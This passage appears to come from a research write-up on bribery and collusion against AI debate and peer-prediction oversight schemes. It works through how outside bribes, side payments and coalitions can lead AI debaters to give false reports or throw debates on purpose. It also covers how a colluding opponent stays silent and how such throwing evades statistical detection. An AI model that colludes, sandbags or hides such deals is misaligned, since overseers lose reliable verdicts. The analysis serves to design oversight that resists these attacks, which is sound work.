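| 1.00 for each false "unsound" | A's signal and report | 0.75 |
| 0.75 in advance for always saying "unsound" | Nothing, if A keeps its word | 0.75 |
| 1.15 if A says "unsound" and B says "sound" | Both reports | 0.86 |
| 1.00 for every "unsound" | A's report | 1.00 |
| 1.15 if the claim fails | The verdict | 1.15 |
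| 1.54 if A says "unsound" and B says "sound" | Both reports | 1.16 |

(Each offer has to be very slightly higher than the figure shown. The fifth assumes that a claim passes only if both debaters say "sound".)

Under that rule, A's false report changes the verdict only when both debaters have seen "sound", which happens on 65% of claims. Changing the verdict must therefore be worth at least 1.15 to C to justify a cost of 0.75, and about 1.53 to justify a cost of 1.00. An outsider who could see A's signal and wanted A to say "sound" would pay only 0.25 per claim on average, because an honest A already says "sound" three times out of four.

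### A promise that never falls due

The last offer in the table costs more than the similar offer of 1.15, but it works whatever B does. These are A's payoffs once C has made it:

| | B says "sound" | B says "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "sound" | 1.54 from the designer | 0 |
| A says "unsound" | Just over 1.54 from C | 2.62 from the designer |

Saying "unsound" is now a dominant strategy for A, its best choice whatever B reports. A's signal and its opinion of B no longer affect that choice. If B is honest, C must pay on the 75% of claims where B says "sound", for an expected cost of 1.16.

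If C makes the same promise to B, both debaters say "unsound" on every claim, and the designer pays each of them 2.62. C owes nothing, because it promised to pay only if the reports differed. A reader who takes the two reports at face value puts the probability that the claim is sound at 0.05 instead of leaving it at the prior of 0.8.

C may not need to make B an offer, and it has a reason to let B find out about the promise to A. If B knows about the promise, it expects A to say "unsound" and can earn 2.62 by doing the same, whereas an honest "sound" would earn nothing. B doesn't have to be certain. Suppose B has seen "sound" and thinks there is a probability *q* that A will say "unsound" regardless of its signal. Compared with saying "unsound", honesty earns B 1 more if A is honest and 2.62 less if A isn't. B therefore does better by saying "unsound" when 2.62*q* exceeds 1 − *q*, or when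 *q* is above about 28%.

This equilibrium exists without C's promise and already rewards the debaters more than honesty does. The promise removes each debater's uncertainty about whether the other will choose it.

### The general price of an outcome

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies how much an outside party must pay to change behaviour in a game whose rules it can't alter. In the opening example, two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. If they choose different machines, the agent on the fast one gets 6 and the agent on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the fast machine they get 3 each, and if both choose the slow one they get 2 each. The outside party wants them to choose different machines, so it promises 10 to the first agent if both choose the fast machine and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is now dominant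 for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they choose different machines and the outside party pays nothing.

Their theorem gives the price of any combination of choices *z* in a finite game where every player has at least two strategies:

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ maxₓ [*U*ᵢ(*x*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*)].

Here *U*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff, *x* is any choice open to it, and *z*₋ᵢ is the other agents' choices in *z*. The formula adds up the most each agent could gain by departing from *z* while everyone else keeps to it. A combination costs the outsider nothing exactly when it is already an equilibrium.

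An outsider pays nothing to have both debaters report "unsound", since neither could gain by changing its report. Making A always say "unsound" and B always say "sound" would cost 1.54 + 2.62 = 4.16. When debaters are rewarded for agreement, an outsider can therefore get any unanimous answer for free but must pay in full for disagreement.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outside party can see what the agents do, that the agents believe its promises, and that it can offer payments but can't impose fines. Beyond that, they assume only that the agents don't use dominated strategies. But private signals can undermine the result. In one of their examples, the outside party wants an agent to choose different actions after different signals, but it can see only the actions. It would have to make contradictory promises, so no budget is large enough.

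C avoids this problem because it wants the same report after every signal, and promises based only on the reports can make a fixed report dominant. A well-meaning outsider could not use such promises to make honesty dominant. If B always said "sound", the amount A earned for each report would not depend on what A had seen, so A could not strictly prefer "sound" after one signal and "unsound" after the other.

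### Bribing a committee

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) traces the same idea in economics back at least to Crémer and McLean (1985). In its example, three neighbours vote on whether to sell their shared green space to a developer. Each would lose an amount *d* if the sale went through. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting "yes", plus *d* if that vote is decisive. Voting "yes" therefore leaves each neighbour a penny better off than voting "no", whether or not the vote is decisive. All three vote "yes", so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for three cents.

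Dal Bó offers this as one explanation of why political favours seem so cheap, citing US data in which interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. The model assumes that the developer can see every vote and keeps its promises. It also assumes that the neighbours care about the decision but not about how they vote, and that they can't make contracts with one another. In the published version, Dal Bó (2007), a key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently.

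Relaxing the assumptions makes bribery cost money again, but the same changes don't always help in peer prediction. If the developer can pay only for "yes" votes, or only for the committee's decision, it has to spend about 2*d*. Simple offers also cost C more. To make "unsound" the dominant report for both debaters, C would have to offer each a flat payment of more than 1.54 for every such report. C would actually have to pay both, for a total of more than 3.08 per claim.

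A unanimity rule protects Dal Bó's committee because it makes every "yes" decisive, so the developer has to compensate everyone. Requiring both debaters to say "sound" before a claim passes doesn't give the same protection, because their rewards depend on whether their reports match and not on what happens to the claim. An outsider who wants the claim to pass can promise each debater just over 2.62 for saying "sound" when the other says "unsound". Both then say "sound", so the outsider pays nothing.

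Dal Bó also considers voters who lose an amount *c* by voting the wrong way, for example because it troubles their conscience or angers their constituents. The price for a committee of three is then the smaller of 3*c* and 2(*d* + *c*). Suppose A and B similarly lose *c* for each false report because they dislike lying. C can raise its promise from 1.54 to 1.54 + *c*. As long as *c* is below 2.62, C still pays nothing, because the designer's payment for agreement more than makes up for the debaters' loss.

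Competition between bribers protects better. Dal Bó notes that free capture disappears when several outsiders can make offers, although it can survive if making an offer has a cost. Suppose a rival, D, wants "sound" and promises each debater just over 2.62 for saying "sound" when the other says "unsound". With C's promise also in force, each debater slightly prefers to disagree with the other. If they disagree, D owes the one who said "sound" just over 2.62 and C owes the other 1.54, so neither outsider can rely on getting its answer for free.

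Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find that the cheapest way to guarantee a committee's decision is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because the proposal seems likely to pass anyway. In their model, larger committees and transparent voting lower the cost, while a demanding majority requirement combined with diverse members raises it. Adding more debaters who are paid for agreement would therefore not by itself raise the price C must pay.

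### The P + epsilon attack

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes almost the same promise as C's offer of just over 1.54 to a debater, but in a setting closer to a truth serum. SchellingCoin was a proposal for getting facts about the outside world onto a blockchain by having users vote on them. Anyone who voted with the majority would receive *P*, and everyone else would receive nothing. Buterin credits Andrew Miller with the attack, in which an outsider promises *P* + ε to everyone who votes for a falsehood, payable only if the majority votes for the truth. Voting for the falsehood then pays *P* if it wins and *P* + ε if it loses, so every voter does best by voting for it. The falsehood therefore wins, and the attacker pays nothing.

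Buterin assumes that voters trust the attacker to pay, perhaps because a contract on the blockchain or an escrow provider guarantees it, and that most of them aren't altruists. He also considers whether some voters could take the bribe without letting the falsehood win. Just over half would vote for the truth and collect the ordinary reward, while the rest would vote for the falsehood and collect the bribe. But this arrangement would collapse, because each voter would earn more by moving further towards the falsehood. Two debaters have even less reason to try it, since they would collect 1.54 between them by disagreeing and 5.24 by both saying "unsound".

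Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, possibly because enough miners are altruistic to make an attacker doubt that the attack would succeed. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a later reply to his post, suggests that even the plain voting scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery.

Some field evidence comes from Kleros, a platform that settles disputes by paying jurors to vote with the majority. In a pilot, people submitted pictures of the "doge" meme and jurors voted on whether each one qualified. Some participants submitted pictures of cats and tried to bribe the jurors. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports that simple promises to share the winnings bought few votes, perhaps because nothing guaranteed payment. Other attackers made P + epsilon offers through smart contracts, which are programs that pay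 out automatically. In the final round of one dispute, when no further appeal was possible, jurors took the bribe in 24 of 122 votes. Across all the guaranteed offers, they took it in 33 of 163. In one case the attacker won the first two rounds, but a community member appealed and the attacker lost 14–0 in a round with no bribe.

If every juror had followed the dominant strategy, all 163 votes would have gone to the attackers. Kleros suggests that many jurors wanted the project to succeed, didn't think it worth working out why the bribe was a safe bet, or suspected a trapdoor in the contract. Several jurors said the bribes were too small. Kleros was reporting on the security of its own platform, and the 163 votes represent far fewer independent decisions, because the whole pilot had only 49 juror addresses and most jurors who faced the offer repeatedly responded the same way each time.

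The pilot shows that an offer that should cost nothing can become expensive if enough people refuse it. It is weaker evidence about AI debaters, because an agent that maximises its reward would have no loyalty to the project and would easily work out the payoffs, though it might still doubt that C would pay.

### A disputed vote on Polymarket

Polymarket, a platform where users bet on future events, uses a similar voting system called UMA to settle disputed bets. Anyone can propose an outcome by staking a bond, and if someone challenges it, holders of UMA's tokens vote. Voters with more tokens have more votes, and those in the minority pay a penalty.

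In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April, with about $7 million at stake. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March and that the bet resolved as "yes", even though the two governments had not announced an agreement. ForkLog relayed a claim that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund them.

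The allegation was about concentrated votes, not payments to other voters, so this wasn't a P + epsilon attack. One holder with a quarter of the votes can't win alone, but UMA penalises voters in the minority, so other voters who expect a large holder to win have a reason to vote with it even without being paid.

Voters often have a stake in the outcome. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of a year of disputes. In more than 300 of them, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the bet. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money. Polymarket said only 0.2% of its betting contracts lead to a UMA vote. Vigna (2026), in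 *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. The evidence so far shows that voters have conflicts of interest, but not that anyone has paid for votes.

### Paying a debater to lose

When a judge's verdict sets the reward, C has to buy something different. Suppose the judge is honest, the winner receives *s*, and the loser receives −*s*. The debater arguing for the truth wins with probability *p*, and C gains *v* if the false side wins.

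C could offer the debater on the false side a bonus for winning, but this could buy only extra effort, and a system trained to win debates probably already tries nearly as hard as it can. The debater on the true side can offer C more, because it can lose on purpose.

This debater, A, expects *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s*, or (2*p* − 1)*s*, if it argues honestly. If it throws the debate, it gets −*s*, so throwing lowers its expected reward by 2*ps*. Throwing also raises the chance of a false verdict from 1 − *p* to 1, which is worth *pv* to C. Paying A to throw the debate is therefore worthwhile for C when *pv* exceeds 2*ps*, that is, when *v* exceeds 2*s*.

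The threshold for *v* above which the bribe is worthwhile doesn't depend on *p*, the honest side's chance of winning. With *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.6, C pays 1.2 and gains 0.6*v*. At *p* = 0.9, it pays 1.8 and gains 0.9*v*. The threshold is 2 in both cases, because the deal changes the result only in debates that A would have won, and in each of those A loses 2*s* and C gains *v*. So improving the debate format to make the truth win more often doesn't make this kind of bribe less attractive.

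The calculation assumes that A knows which side is true, can lose whenever it chooses, cares only about its expected reward plus payments, and keeps its side of the deal. The last assumption matters most. If C can pay only when it sees a false verdict, it must offer more than 2*s*, or A would do better by trying to win. C then also pays for debates that A would have lost anyway, which raises the threshold to 2*s*/*p*. The threshold is 3.3*s* at *p* = 0.6 and 2.2*s* at *p* = 0.9, so a more reliable debate is easier to corrupt under this type of contract.

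C could also pay less if it can deal with B as well. The debate is zero-sum, so B gains the 2*ps that A loses, and C can charge B for arranging A's defeat and pass the money on to A. In principle any stake above zero would then be enough, much as C's promise became free in the claim-checking example once it reached both debaters.

If B notices A arguing badly, it has an incentive not to tell the judge, because B wins when A loses on purpose and would put that win at risk by exposing the deal. The original case for debate relies on each side's interest in pointing out the other's false statements, but B has no interest in pointing out that A has left out a strong argument. Under peer prediction, B does lose money when A says "unsound" on every claim, but if B finds out, its best response is to say "unsound" too.

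The judge has a reason to object but may not know enough to do so. Conceding the debate would look suspicious, but A can leave out its best objection, and the judge probably won't notice because it relies on A to raise objections it doesn't already know. If A threw debates often, its record could eventually reveal this. Suppose the honest side normally wins 90% of the time and A throws one debate in ten, reducing its win rate on the true side to 81%. Detecting that drop would take roughly 84 debates in which someone knew the right answer, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching it. An outsider who needs only one false verdict would leave no such pattern. A winning record would not rule out every kind of outside influence either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can pursue a second aim through its choice of arguments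 while still winning.

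## When the third agent is also a respondent

When C is a respondent, it can reward A through its own report as well as with money. Suppose A and C form a coalition, meaning they choose their reports together to raise their combined payoff and divide it with side payments. B is honest, so the coalition controls two of the three reports.

The designer scores the agents in a circle: A against C, C against B, and B against A. This is a precaution, because if the designer scored A and C against each other, both would gain by always saying "unsound" and neither would need compensation.

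### Matching payments

Under the claim-checking payments, an honest agent earns 1.40 on average. If A and C say "unsound" on every claim, A's report always matches C's, so A earns 2.62, a gain of 1.22. C's average falls to 0.66, a loss of 0.75, because B says "unsound" on only a quarter of claims. The pair gains 0.47 in total, but C has no reason to take part unless A pays it at least 0.75.

The payment therefore goes in the opposite direction from the outsider's bribe. The deal's weak point is C's promise, because once A expects C to say "unsound", A does best to say it too, but C still earns 1 more by reporting "sound" when it has seen "sound". If A can observe only C's report, it must pay 1.00 for every "unsound" and gains 0.22.

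None of this requires C to care about the verdict. If C does want the claim to fail, it can take the 0.75 loss itself and just tell A what it will report. An outsider would pay the same 0.75 for A's report alone. The loss is even smaller for a respondent that wants the claim to pass, since always saying "sound" loses the pair only 0.11 per claim.

B also loses 0.75 when the pair always says "unsound", because the designer scores B against A. The designer's total bill falls from 4.21 to 3.93 per claim, so the designer can't detect the collusion by looking for a rise in spending.

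If A and C can share their signals before reporting, they can do slightly better. Their best plan is to report "sound" when both saw "sound" and "unsound" otherwise, which gains them 0.48. A simpler plan is for C to report honestly and A to copy that report. A then gains 0.41, C loses nothing, and C only has to tell A what it will report.

### Robust BTS

Robust BTS scores A's answer by shifting B's forecast toward it and comparing the result with C's answer. It scores C's answer the same way, by shifting A's forecast and comparing the result with B's answer. Honest play gives A and C a combined score of 3.43.

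If both always say "sound", the pair gets 3.59. A gains 0.27, mainly because it can forecast C's answer with certainty. C loses 0.11, but not because of its own false reports. The designer can't shift A's 100% forecast in either direction, so it scores C as if C had forecast "sound" with certainty, whatever C says. C therefore gains nothing by breaking the deal after A has submitted its forecast, whereas under matching payments it could gain 1 by doing so whenever it saw "sound".

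If C stays honest and A copies C, the pair gets 3.60, with A gaining 0.23 and C losing 0.06. If they share their signals, the total rises to 3.70. They then say "unsound" only if both saw "unsound", and C uses A's signal to improve its forecast of B. A gains 0.26 and C roughly breaks even, so they hardly need a side payment.

These amounts are small because robust BTS pays on a small scale. An agent that lies alone after seeing "sound" loses only 0.07, and the pair gains two to four times that. Under matching payments, the pair gained about half of what a lone liar lost. Robust BTS does better against a C that wants the claim to fail, because the pair loses 0.74 by always saying "unsound".

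### Source and target with an honest expert

Now B is the expert, and a random draw decides which of A and C is the source and which is the target. The target version of the scheme rewards the target according to how much B's forecast of the target's report improves.

Honest reports earn the target an average of 0.045. If A and C both say "unsound" on every claim, the target earns 0.82 when B has seen "sound" and 0.28 when B has seen "unsound". The average is 0.69, about fifteen times the honest figure. (In bits, the two averages are 0.99 and 0.07.) A and C are equally likely to be the target, so both gain without either paying the other. The same plan also works in the source version, where it raises the source's average payment from 0.96 to 4.00.

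The scheme rewards reports that surprise B at first and seem less surprising after the source has spoken. A pair that shares its signals therefore does best by saying "unsound" on every claim except those that both have found to be unsound. On those claims B has probably seen "unsound" too, so two reports of "sound" earn more.

An expert that earns more for accurate forecasts won't be fooled indefinitely. If B learns that the answer is always "unsound", it forecasts 100% both before and after hearing the source, and the target earns nothing. If the answer instead depends on a shared coin toss, B can give each answer only 50% at first, and raises the right one to 100% after hearing the source. The target then earns ln 2, or about 0.69, even if B fully understands the scheme.

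| Scheme | What A and C do | A's change | C's change | Pair's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching payments | Always say "unsound" | +1.22 | −0.75 | 0.47 |
| Matching payments | A copies an honest C | +0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Matching payments | Say "sound" only if both saw it | +0.51 | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| Robust BTS | Always say "sound" | +0.27 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| Robust BTS | A copies an honest C | +0.23 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
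| Robust BTS | Say "unsound" only if both saw it | +0.26 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Source, target and expert | Always say "unsound" | +0.32 | +0.32 | 0.64 |
| Source, target and expert | Target copies an honest source | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0.15 |

(The changes are averages per claim, compared with honest reporting. The three schemes pay on different scales.)

### What copying leaves for the reader

When A copies an honest C, A's information is lost but C's is kept. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such copying could be rather "benign" in practice, because at least one member of the coalition has done the check. In their view, the colluders then resemble one voter with extra weight.

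That is a fair description if the reader knows about the copying. Such a reader counts matching reports from A and C as one. If A and C say "sound" and B says "unsound", this reader puts the probability that the claim is sound at 0.74, while a reader who takes all three reports at face value puts it at 0.94. If A and C say "unsound" and B says "sound", the informed reader again arrives at 0.74, but the uninformed reader arrives at 0.25. The copying makes little difference when B and C agree. It does the most damage on disputed claims, where an honest third report would have been most useful.

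### Which coalitions a designer can resist

The three cases use particular formulas, and a better formula might do more. Jurca and Faltings examine what any payment rule can achieve when the designer knows the prior and rewards each agent based on its own report and how many others said "sound". They vary who can collude, whether the colluders can follow different plans, and whether the colluders can make side payments.

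| Who can collude | Side payments? | What the designer can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on one common plan | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium in which all follow the same plan, given at least four respondents |
| Everyone, on different plans | No | Other equilibria exist, but each leaves someone worse off than honesty does |
| Some, on one common plan | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium for the colluders in every simulated case, though without a proof |
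| Some, on different plans | No | Honesty can be each colluder's best report whatever the other colluders say, if at most half collude |
| Some, on different plans | Yes | Honesty can be the coalition's best plan even with a single honest respondent left |
| Everyone, on different plans | Yes | Nothing |

The last row holds because each combination of reports has a fixed total payment, so a coalition of everyone can choose the combination with the highest total, whatever its members have seen. A designer could make all the totals equal, as a zero-sum rule does, but then the coalition would earn the same whether or not it reported the truth.

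This protection needs at least four respondents, as the first row shows, so it isn't available with only two debaters and C. To reward honesty, the designer must favour an "unsound" report when some number of the other respondents say "sound", and favour a "sound" report when some higher number do. To stop everyone from agreeing on one answer, neither number can be zero or all of the others. With three respondents, each has only two others, so the designer needs two different numbers but can use only one.

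With four respondents, Jurca and Faltings solve this by paying for a report when all but one of the others agree with it. In the claim-checking example, an agent who reports "unsound" earns about 12.4 if exactly two of the other three agree, and one who reports "sound" earns about 6.3 if exactly two agree. Agents earn nothing if all four give the same report. An honest agent earns about 1.8 on average.

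Four colluders could still arrange for three to say "unsound" and one to say "sound". The three would collect 12.4 each and the fourth almost nothing, so without side payments the fourth would refuse. With side payments, they could get 9.3 each, five times the honest average. So a scheme can rely on one colluder's loss to deter collusion only if the others can't compensate that colluder.

### The limit of one half

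A stronger form of protection would make honesty A's best report whatever C reports. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule of the kind they consider can give colluders this incentive when they make up more than half of the respondents, as A and C do here, being two of the three.

With three respondents, let *d*₁ be the extra amount A earns by saying "sound" instead of "unsound" when exactly one of the other two says "sound". If C says "unsound", B's answer determines whether the number of others saying "sound" is zero or one. An honest B is more likely to say "sound" if A has seen "sound", so to make A honest after both signals, the designer must pay A more for saying "sound" when the count is one. That makes *d*₁ positive. If C says "sound", B's answer determines whether the count is one or two, and by the same argument the designer must pay A more for saying "unsound" when the count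 is one, which makes *d*₁ negative. Since *d*₁ can't be both positive and negative, the designer can't make A honest in both cases.

The bound applies because the designer can't tell which reports are honest. If the designer knew B was honest, it could score A against B alone, and C's report would no longer affect A's payment.

If the designer adds a fourth, honest respondent, the coalition makes up exactly half of the respondents and the protection becomes possible. Jurca and Faltings give payments that achieve it for the same probabilities, with none above 3.58. An agent that has seen "sound" then expects to earn 1 more for the truth than for a lie, whatever its fellow colluder says (1.72 against 0.72 in one case, 1.14 against 0.14 in the other).

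They also generated 5,000 random problems to see how the cost of protection grows. Protection cost almost nothing while fewer than a third of the respondents colluded, and above that the cost rose exponentially. In more than 95% of the problems, they found payments that withstood the largest coalition the theorem allows. But these results exclude side payments, and a colluder that has made a deal with A may be willing to report against its own interest.

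### Paying the coalition for a forecast

When agents can pay each other, the designer has to reward them so that a coalition earns the most in total by being honest. Jurca and Faltings show that one honest respondent is enough to make this possible, even if the colluders share their signals and know how they will divide the money.

Their method treats the coalition as one forecaster. A and C together can submit zero, one or two reports of "sound". If they report truthfully, they believe that B will say "sound" with probability 0.19, 0.70 or 0.89, respectively. The designer converts the number of "sound" reports into the corresponding forecast, scores it against B's report with a proper scoring rule, and sets A's and C's payments so that they add up to that score. Lying about the number then lowers the coalition's expected score, as it would for a single agent.

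In the claim-checking example with three respondents, the cheapest payments that give the pair a margin of 1 cost only 2.26 per honest report, but they don't deter an agent from lying alone. If A has seen "unsound" and the others are honest, A earns 1.63 more by saying "sound". The pair's total falls, but A's payment rises at C's expense. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that a scheme built for one size of coalition need not deter a smaller one. They expect that it will in practice, but it doesn't in this example.

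The designer can add the condition that a lone liar must also lose at least 1. The cheapest payments that satisfy both conditions are these:

| Report | Neither of the others says "sound" | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sound" | 20.74 | 6.18 | 8.21 |
| "unsound" | 25.69 | 0 | 8.13 |

An honest agent now earns an average of 9.97, about seven times as much as under the original payments. With the new payments, neither A alone nor A and C together can profit from a lie unless they gain more than 1 from it outside the payments. If C stands to gain *V*, the designer must multiply the whole table by *V*.

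The scheme protects against collusion by the pair, but it also makes B worth recruiting, because all three agents now gain much more by colluding. If all three always say "unsound", each earns 25.69, and none gains by deviating. This agreement raises each agent's earnings by 15.7, compared with 1.22 under the original payments.

The payments needed grow quickly with the size of the coalition. For the same probabilities and six reports, Jurca and Faltings calculate that the largest payment needed is 45.54 against an agent controlling three of the reports and 5,569 against one controlling five. The payments grow because additional signals soon barely change the coalition's forecast. A group that has seen four "sound" signals out of five expects the last respondent to say "sound" with probability 0.899, and a group that has seen five out of five expects it with probability 0.900. The designer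 has to set payments so that this small difference in forecast changes the group's expected payment by at least 1.

### The largest harmless coalition

In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) ask how large a group must be before its members can gain by colluding under ordinary peer prediction. The designer scores each agent's report against every other agent's with a proper scoring rule and pays the agent the average score. The colluders agree on a plan before seeing their signals. A plan succeeds if, in expectation, it leaves no member worse off and at least one better off.

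Each colluder loses when the designer compares its false report with an honest agent's, and gains when the designer compares it with a fellow colluder's identical report. Collusion therefore pays once the group makes up a large enough share of the respondents. For a plan of always giving one answer, the largest harmless group among *n* agents is

*k* = ⌊(*n* − 1) × *L* / *G*⌋ + 1.

*L* is the truth margin of an agent that would have to lie to give that answer. *G* is how much more the answer earns when the other agent also gives it than when the other agent disagrees. The brackets mean rounding down. If *G* is zero or negative, no group can profit from that answer. The designer calculates *k* for each answer and takes the smaller result, which can't exceed *n*.

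With the Brier rule in the claim-checking example, *L* is 0.23. For "sound", *G* is 0.74, so the ratio is 0.31. With three respondents, *k* is 1, so any pair can profit. If A and C always say "sound", each gains about 0.035 without a side payment. It takes five respondents to make a pair harmless. The choice of scoring rule can change the threshold slightly. In an example with 100 agents, Han and colleagues find that the largest harmless group has 27 members under the Brier rule and 28 under the logarithmic rule.

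Their definition of a successful plan doesn't allow one member to compensate another. But their proof shows that a group no larger than *k* can't raise its members' average payoff above the honest level. Side payments between members don't change that average, so they wouldn't help such a group.

The threshold rises if agents join a plan only when they expect to gain after every possible signal. In the same example with 100 agents, 40 colluders who always give the more common answer raise their average score from 0.627 to 0.682. But a member that has seen the other signal expects 0.484 from the plan and 0.520 from honesty. Under this condition, groups of up to 44 are harmless. This second result holds only when the number of agents is large enough, so it can't be relied on for a debate with three respondents.

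### Side contracts with and without shared signals

Zhao and colleagues address side payments directly. A scheme is side-contract-proof if a colluding group maximises its total payoff by being honest. In the weak form, each member judges the plan to collude by its own signal alone, because the colluders may not fully trust one another. In the strong form, members share their signals and judge the plan by all of them.

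They prove the weak form for groups up to a certain size. Let *M* be the largest reward or penalty, and suppose that honesty earns at least δ after the cost of checking, while every other strategy loses at least δ. If the designer pays each agent the average of its comparisons with all the others, the scheme is safe as long as colluding and malicious agents together number no more than

(δ / 2*M*) × (*n* − 1).

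Since δ can't exceed *M*, the guarantee never covers two colluders out of three, and covering two takes at least five respondents. In the claim-checking example, with free checks, the best ratio of δ to *M* is about 0.074, and the guarantee first covers a pair at 55 respondents. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may be safe too. It is stricter than Han and colleagues' formula because it allows for agents that behave arbitrarily and requires that an agent that guesses without checking lose money.

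The strong form fails for any scheme that averages pairwise comparisons and pays more for agreement than for disagreement. Suppose A has seen "sound", C has seen "unsound", and the designer averages the matching payments over both comparisons. The pair earns 0.93 by reporting honestly, 2.62 if both say "sound", and 3.40 if both say "unsound". Two colluders who disagree have an incentive to settle on one answer, whatever B reports. Adding honest respondents reduces this incentive, since each colluder's report counts for less of the other's score, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the incentive never disappears.

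They go further and conjecture that, under mild assumptions, no scheme for a single question can be strongly side-contract-proof. The payments of up to 25.69 look like an exception. They deter A and C even when the two share their signals, because the payments depend on the total number of "sound" reports rather than an average of pairwise comparisons. But they work only if B is honest and the designer knows the prior.

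### Why the results don't conflict

The results seem to give very different limits on coalition size: one member, half of the respondents, or all but one. They make different assumptions about what the colluders can share and what the designer can rely on.

| Result | Do colluders share signals? | Can they make side payments? | Does it protect against A and C out of three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurca and Faltings, honesty best whatever other colluders say | No | No | No |
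| Jurca and Faltings, one honest respondent | Yes | Yes | Yes, at about seven times the cost once lone liars must lose too |
| Han and colleagues, largest harmless group | No | Not in the definition, but they wouldn't help a harmless group | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, weak form | No | Yes | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, strong form | Yes | Yes | No, if the scheme averages comparisons and favours agreement |

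Jurca and Faltings' two limits on coalition size, one half and all but one, also apply to different goals. When fewer than half of the respondents collude, the designer can make each colluder honest regardless of what the others in the group do. To deter a larger coalition, the designer only has to make honesty maximize the group's total payoff, so a member may still be able to gain at the others' expense, as A could under the payments that cost 2.26.

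Sharing signals changes what each colluder believes B has seen. An agent that has seen "unsound" gives B a 39% chance of having seen "sound", but that rises to 70% if the agent learns that its partner has seen "sound". Payments designed for the first belief can reward a lie under the second. Han and colleagues note that if colluders can share signals freely, honesty is no longer an equilibrium, even against groups of a small fixed size.

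All the positive results in the table also rely on the prior. Jurca and Faltings' designer has to know that two "sound" signals imply 0.89 and one implies 0.70 to set payments that reflect the difference. Zhao and colleagues prove that their scheme tolerates small errors in the prior, but the errors use up the same margin that protects against colluders. Robust BTS and the source-target-expert scheme work without a prior, but A and C can profit from both.

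## What the theory of collusion-proof contracts says

Economists have studied collusion since at least the 1970s in settings such as firms, auctions and public projects, where a designer sets rules for agents who may make deals among themselves. These agents usually have a private interest in the decision, such as what a new bridge would be worth to them, whereas A and C have private signals about a claim and perhaps a stake in the verdict, so much of the theory applies only partly to them.

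### A contract behind the designer's back

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, treat the colluders' deal as a second contract on top of the designer's. The agents learn their private information, the designer announces a rule, and the agents agree to take part. An organiser then proposes a side contract that sets which reports the agents will submit, given what they have learned, and what they will pay one another. These payments must add up to zero. If all the agents accept, they tell the organiser what they know and the organiser enforces the side contract. If any agent refuses, they all report separately.

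The organiser represents the repeated dealings through which real collusion develops. Laffont and Martimort assume that it can enforce any side contract, although no court would, so the model shows the most that colluders could achieve. The organiser's only limitation is that it doesn't know what the agents have learned. It therefore has to set side payments that make each agent willing to tell it the truth.

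A rule is weakly collusion-proof if the organiser can do no better than an empty side contract, meaning one with honest reports and no payments. This definition assumes that refusing a side contract reveals nothing about the agent that refuses. Laffont and Martimort prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only such rules, because if another rule would lead the agents to a profitable deal, the designer can write the result of that deal into the rule.

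### A judge that a debater can bribe

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986), Tirole argues that coalitions can greatly reduce supervision and communication within an organisation. In the model, a supervisor watches an agent on behalf of a principal. The supervisor may find evidence against the agent, which it can hide but can't forge. The agent may therefore pay the supervisor to report finding nothing. C is in the supervisor's position when C is a judge whom A can bribe.

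Suppose A defends the claim, earning 1 if C passes it and −1 if C rejects it. The claim is unsound with probability 0.2, and if it is unsound, C has a 0.85 probability of finding a flaw it can demonstrate. C therefore finds a flaw in 17% of claims, and A would pay up to 2 to keep each one hidden. If the designer pays C at least 2 for each flaw it demonstrates, C has no reason to accept A's bribe. At a payment of 2, this costs the designer an average of 0.34 per claim.

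If C also gains *V* when an unsound claim passes, the reward must rise to 2 + *V*. The deal fails only if A and C together earn no more by hiding the flaw than by revealing it, so it doesn't matter who would pay whom. Paying A by peer prediction instead of by verdict removes the 2 but leaves *V*.

The reward for evidence doesn't work if C has only an opinion, because C would say "unsound" every time or demand money from A for not saying it. The designer would instead have to score C's report against an honest, independent check. Doubling the claim-checking payments would make C lose 2 by lying after either signal, at an average cost of 2.81 per claim. Protecting an opinion therefore costs about eight times as much as protecting evidence that C can't forge.

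A can also pay C not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model. In the example, suppose A doesn't know whether its claim is sound, and checking takes C effort worth 0.1. With a reward of exactly 2, C expects to earn 0.34 from looking and A expects to lose the same amount, so the pair saves 0.1 if C doesn't look. The designer has to raise the reward to 2.59 to prevent this. The increase is small if checking takes little effort and often finds something. In the paper's full model, the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

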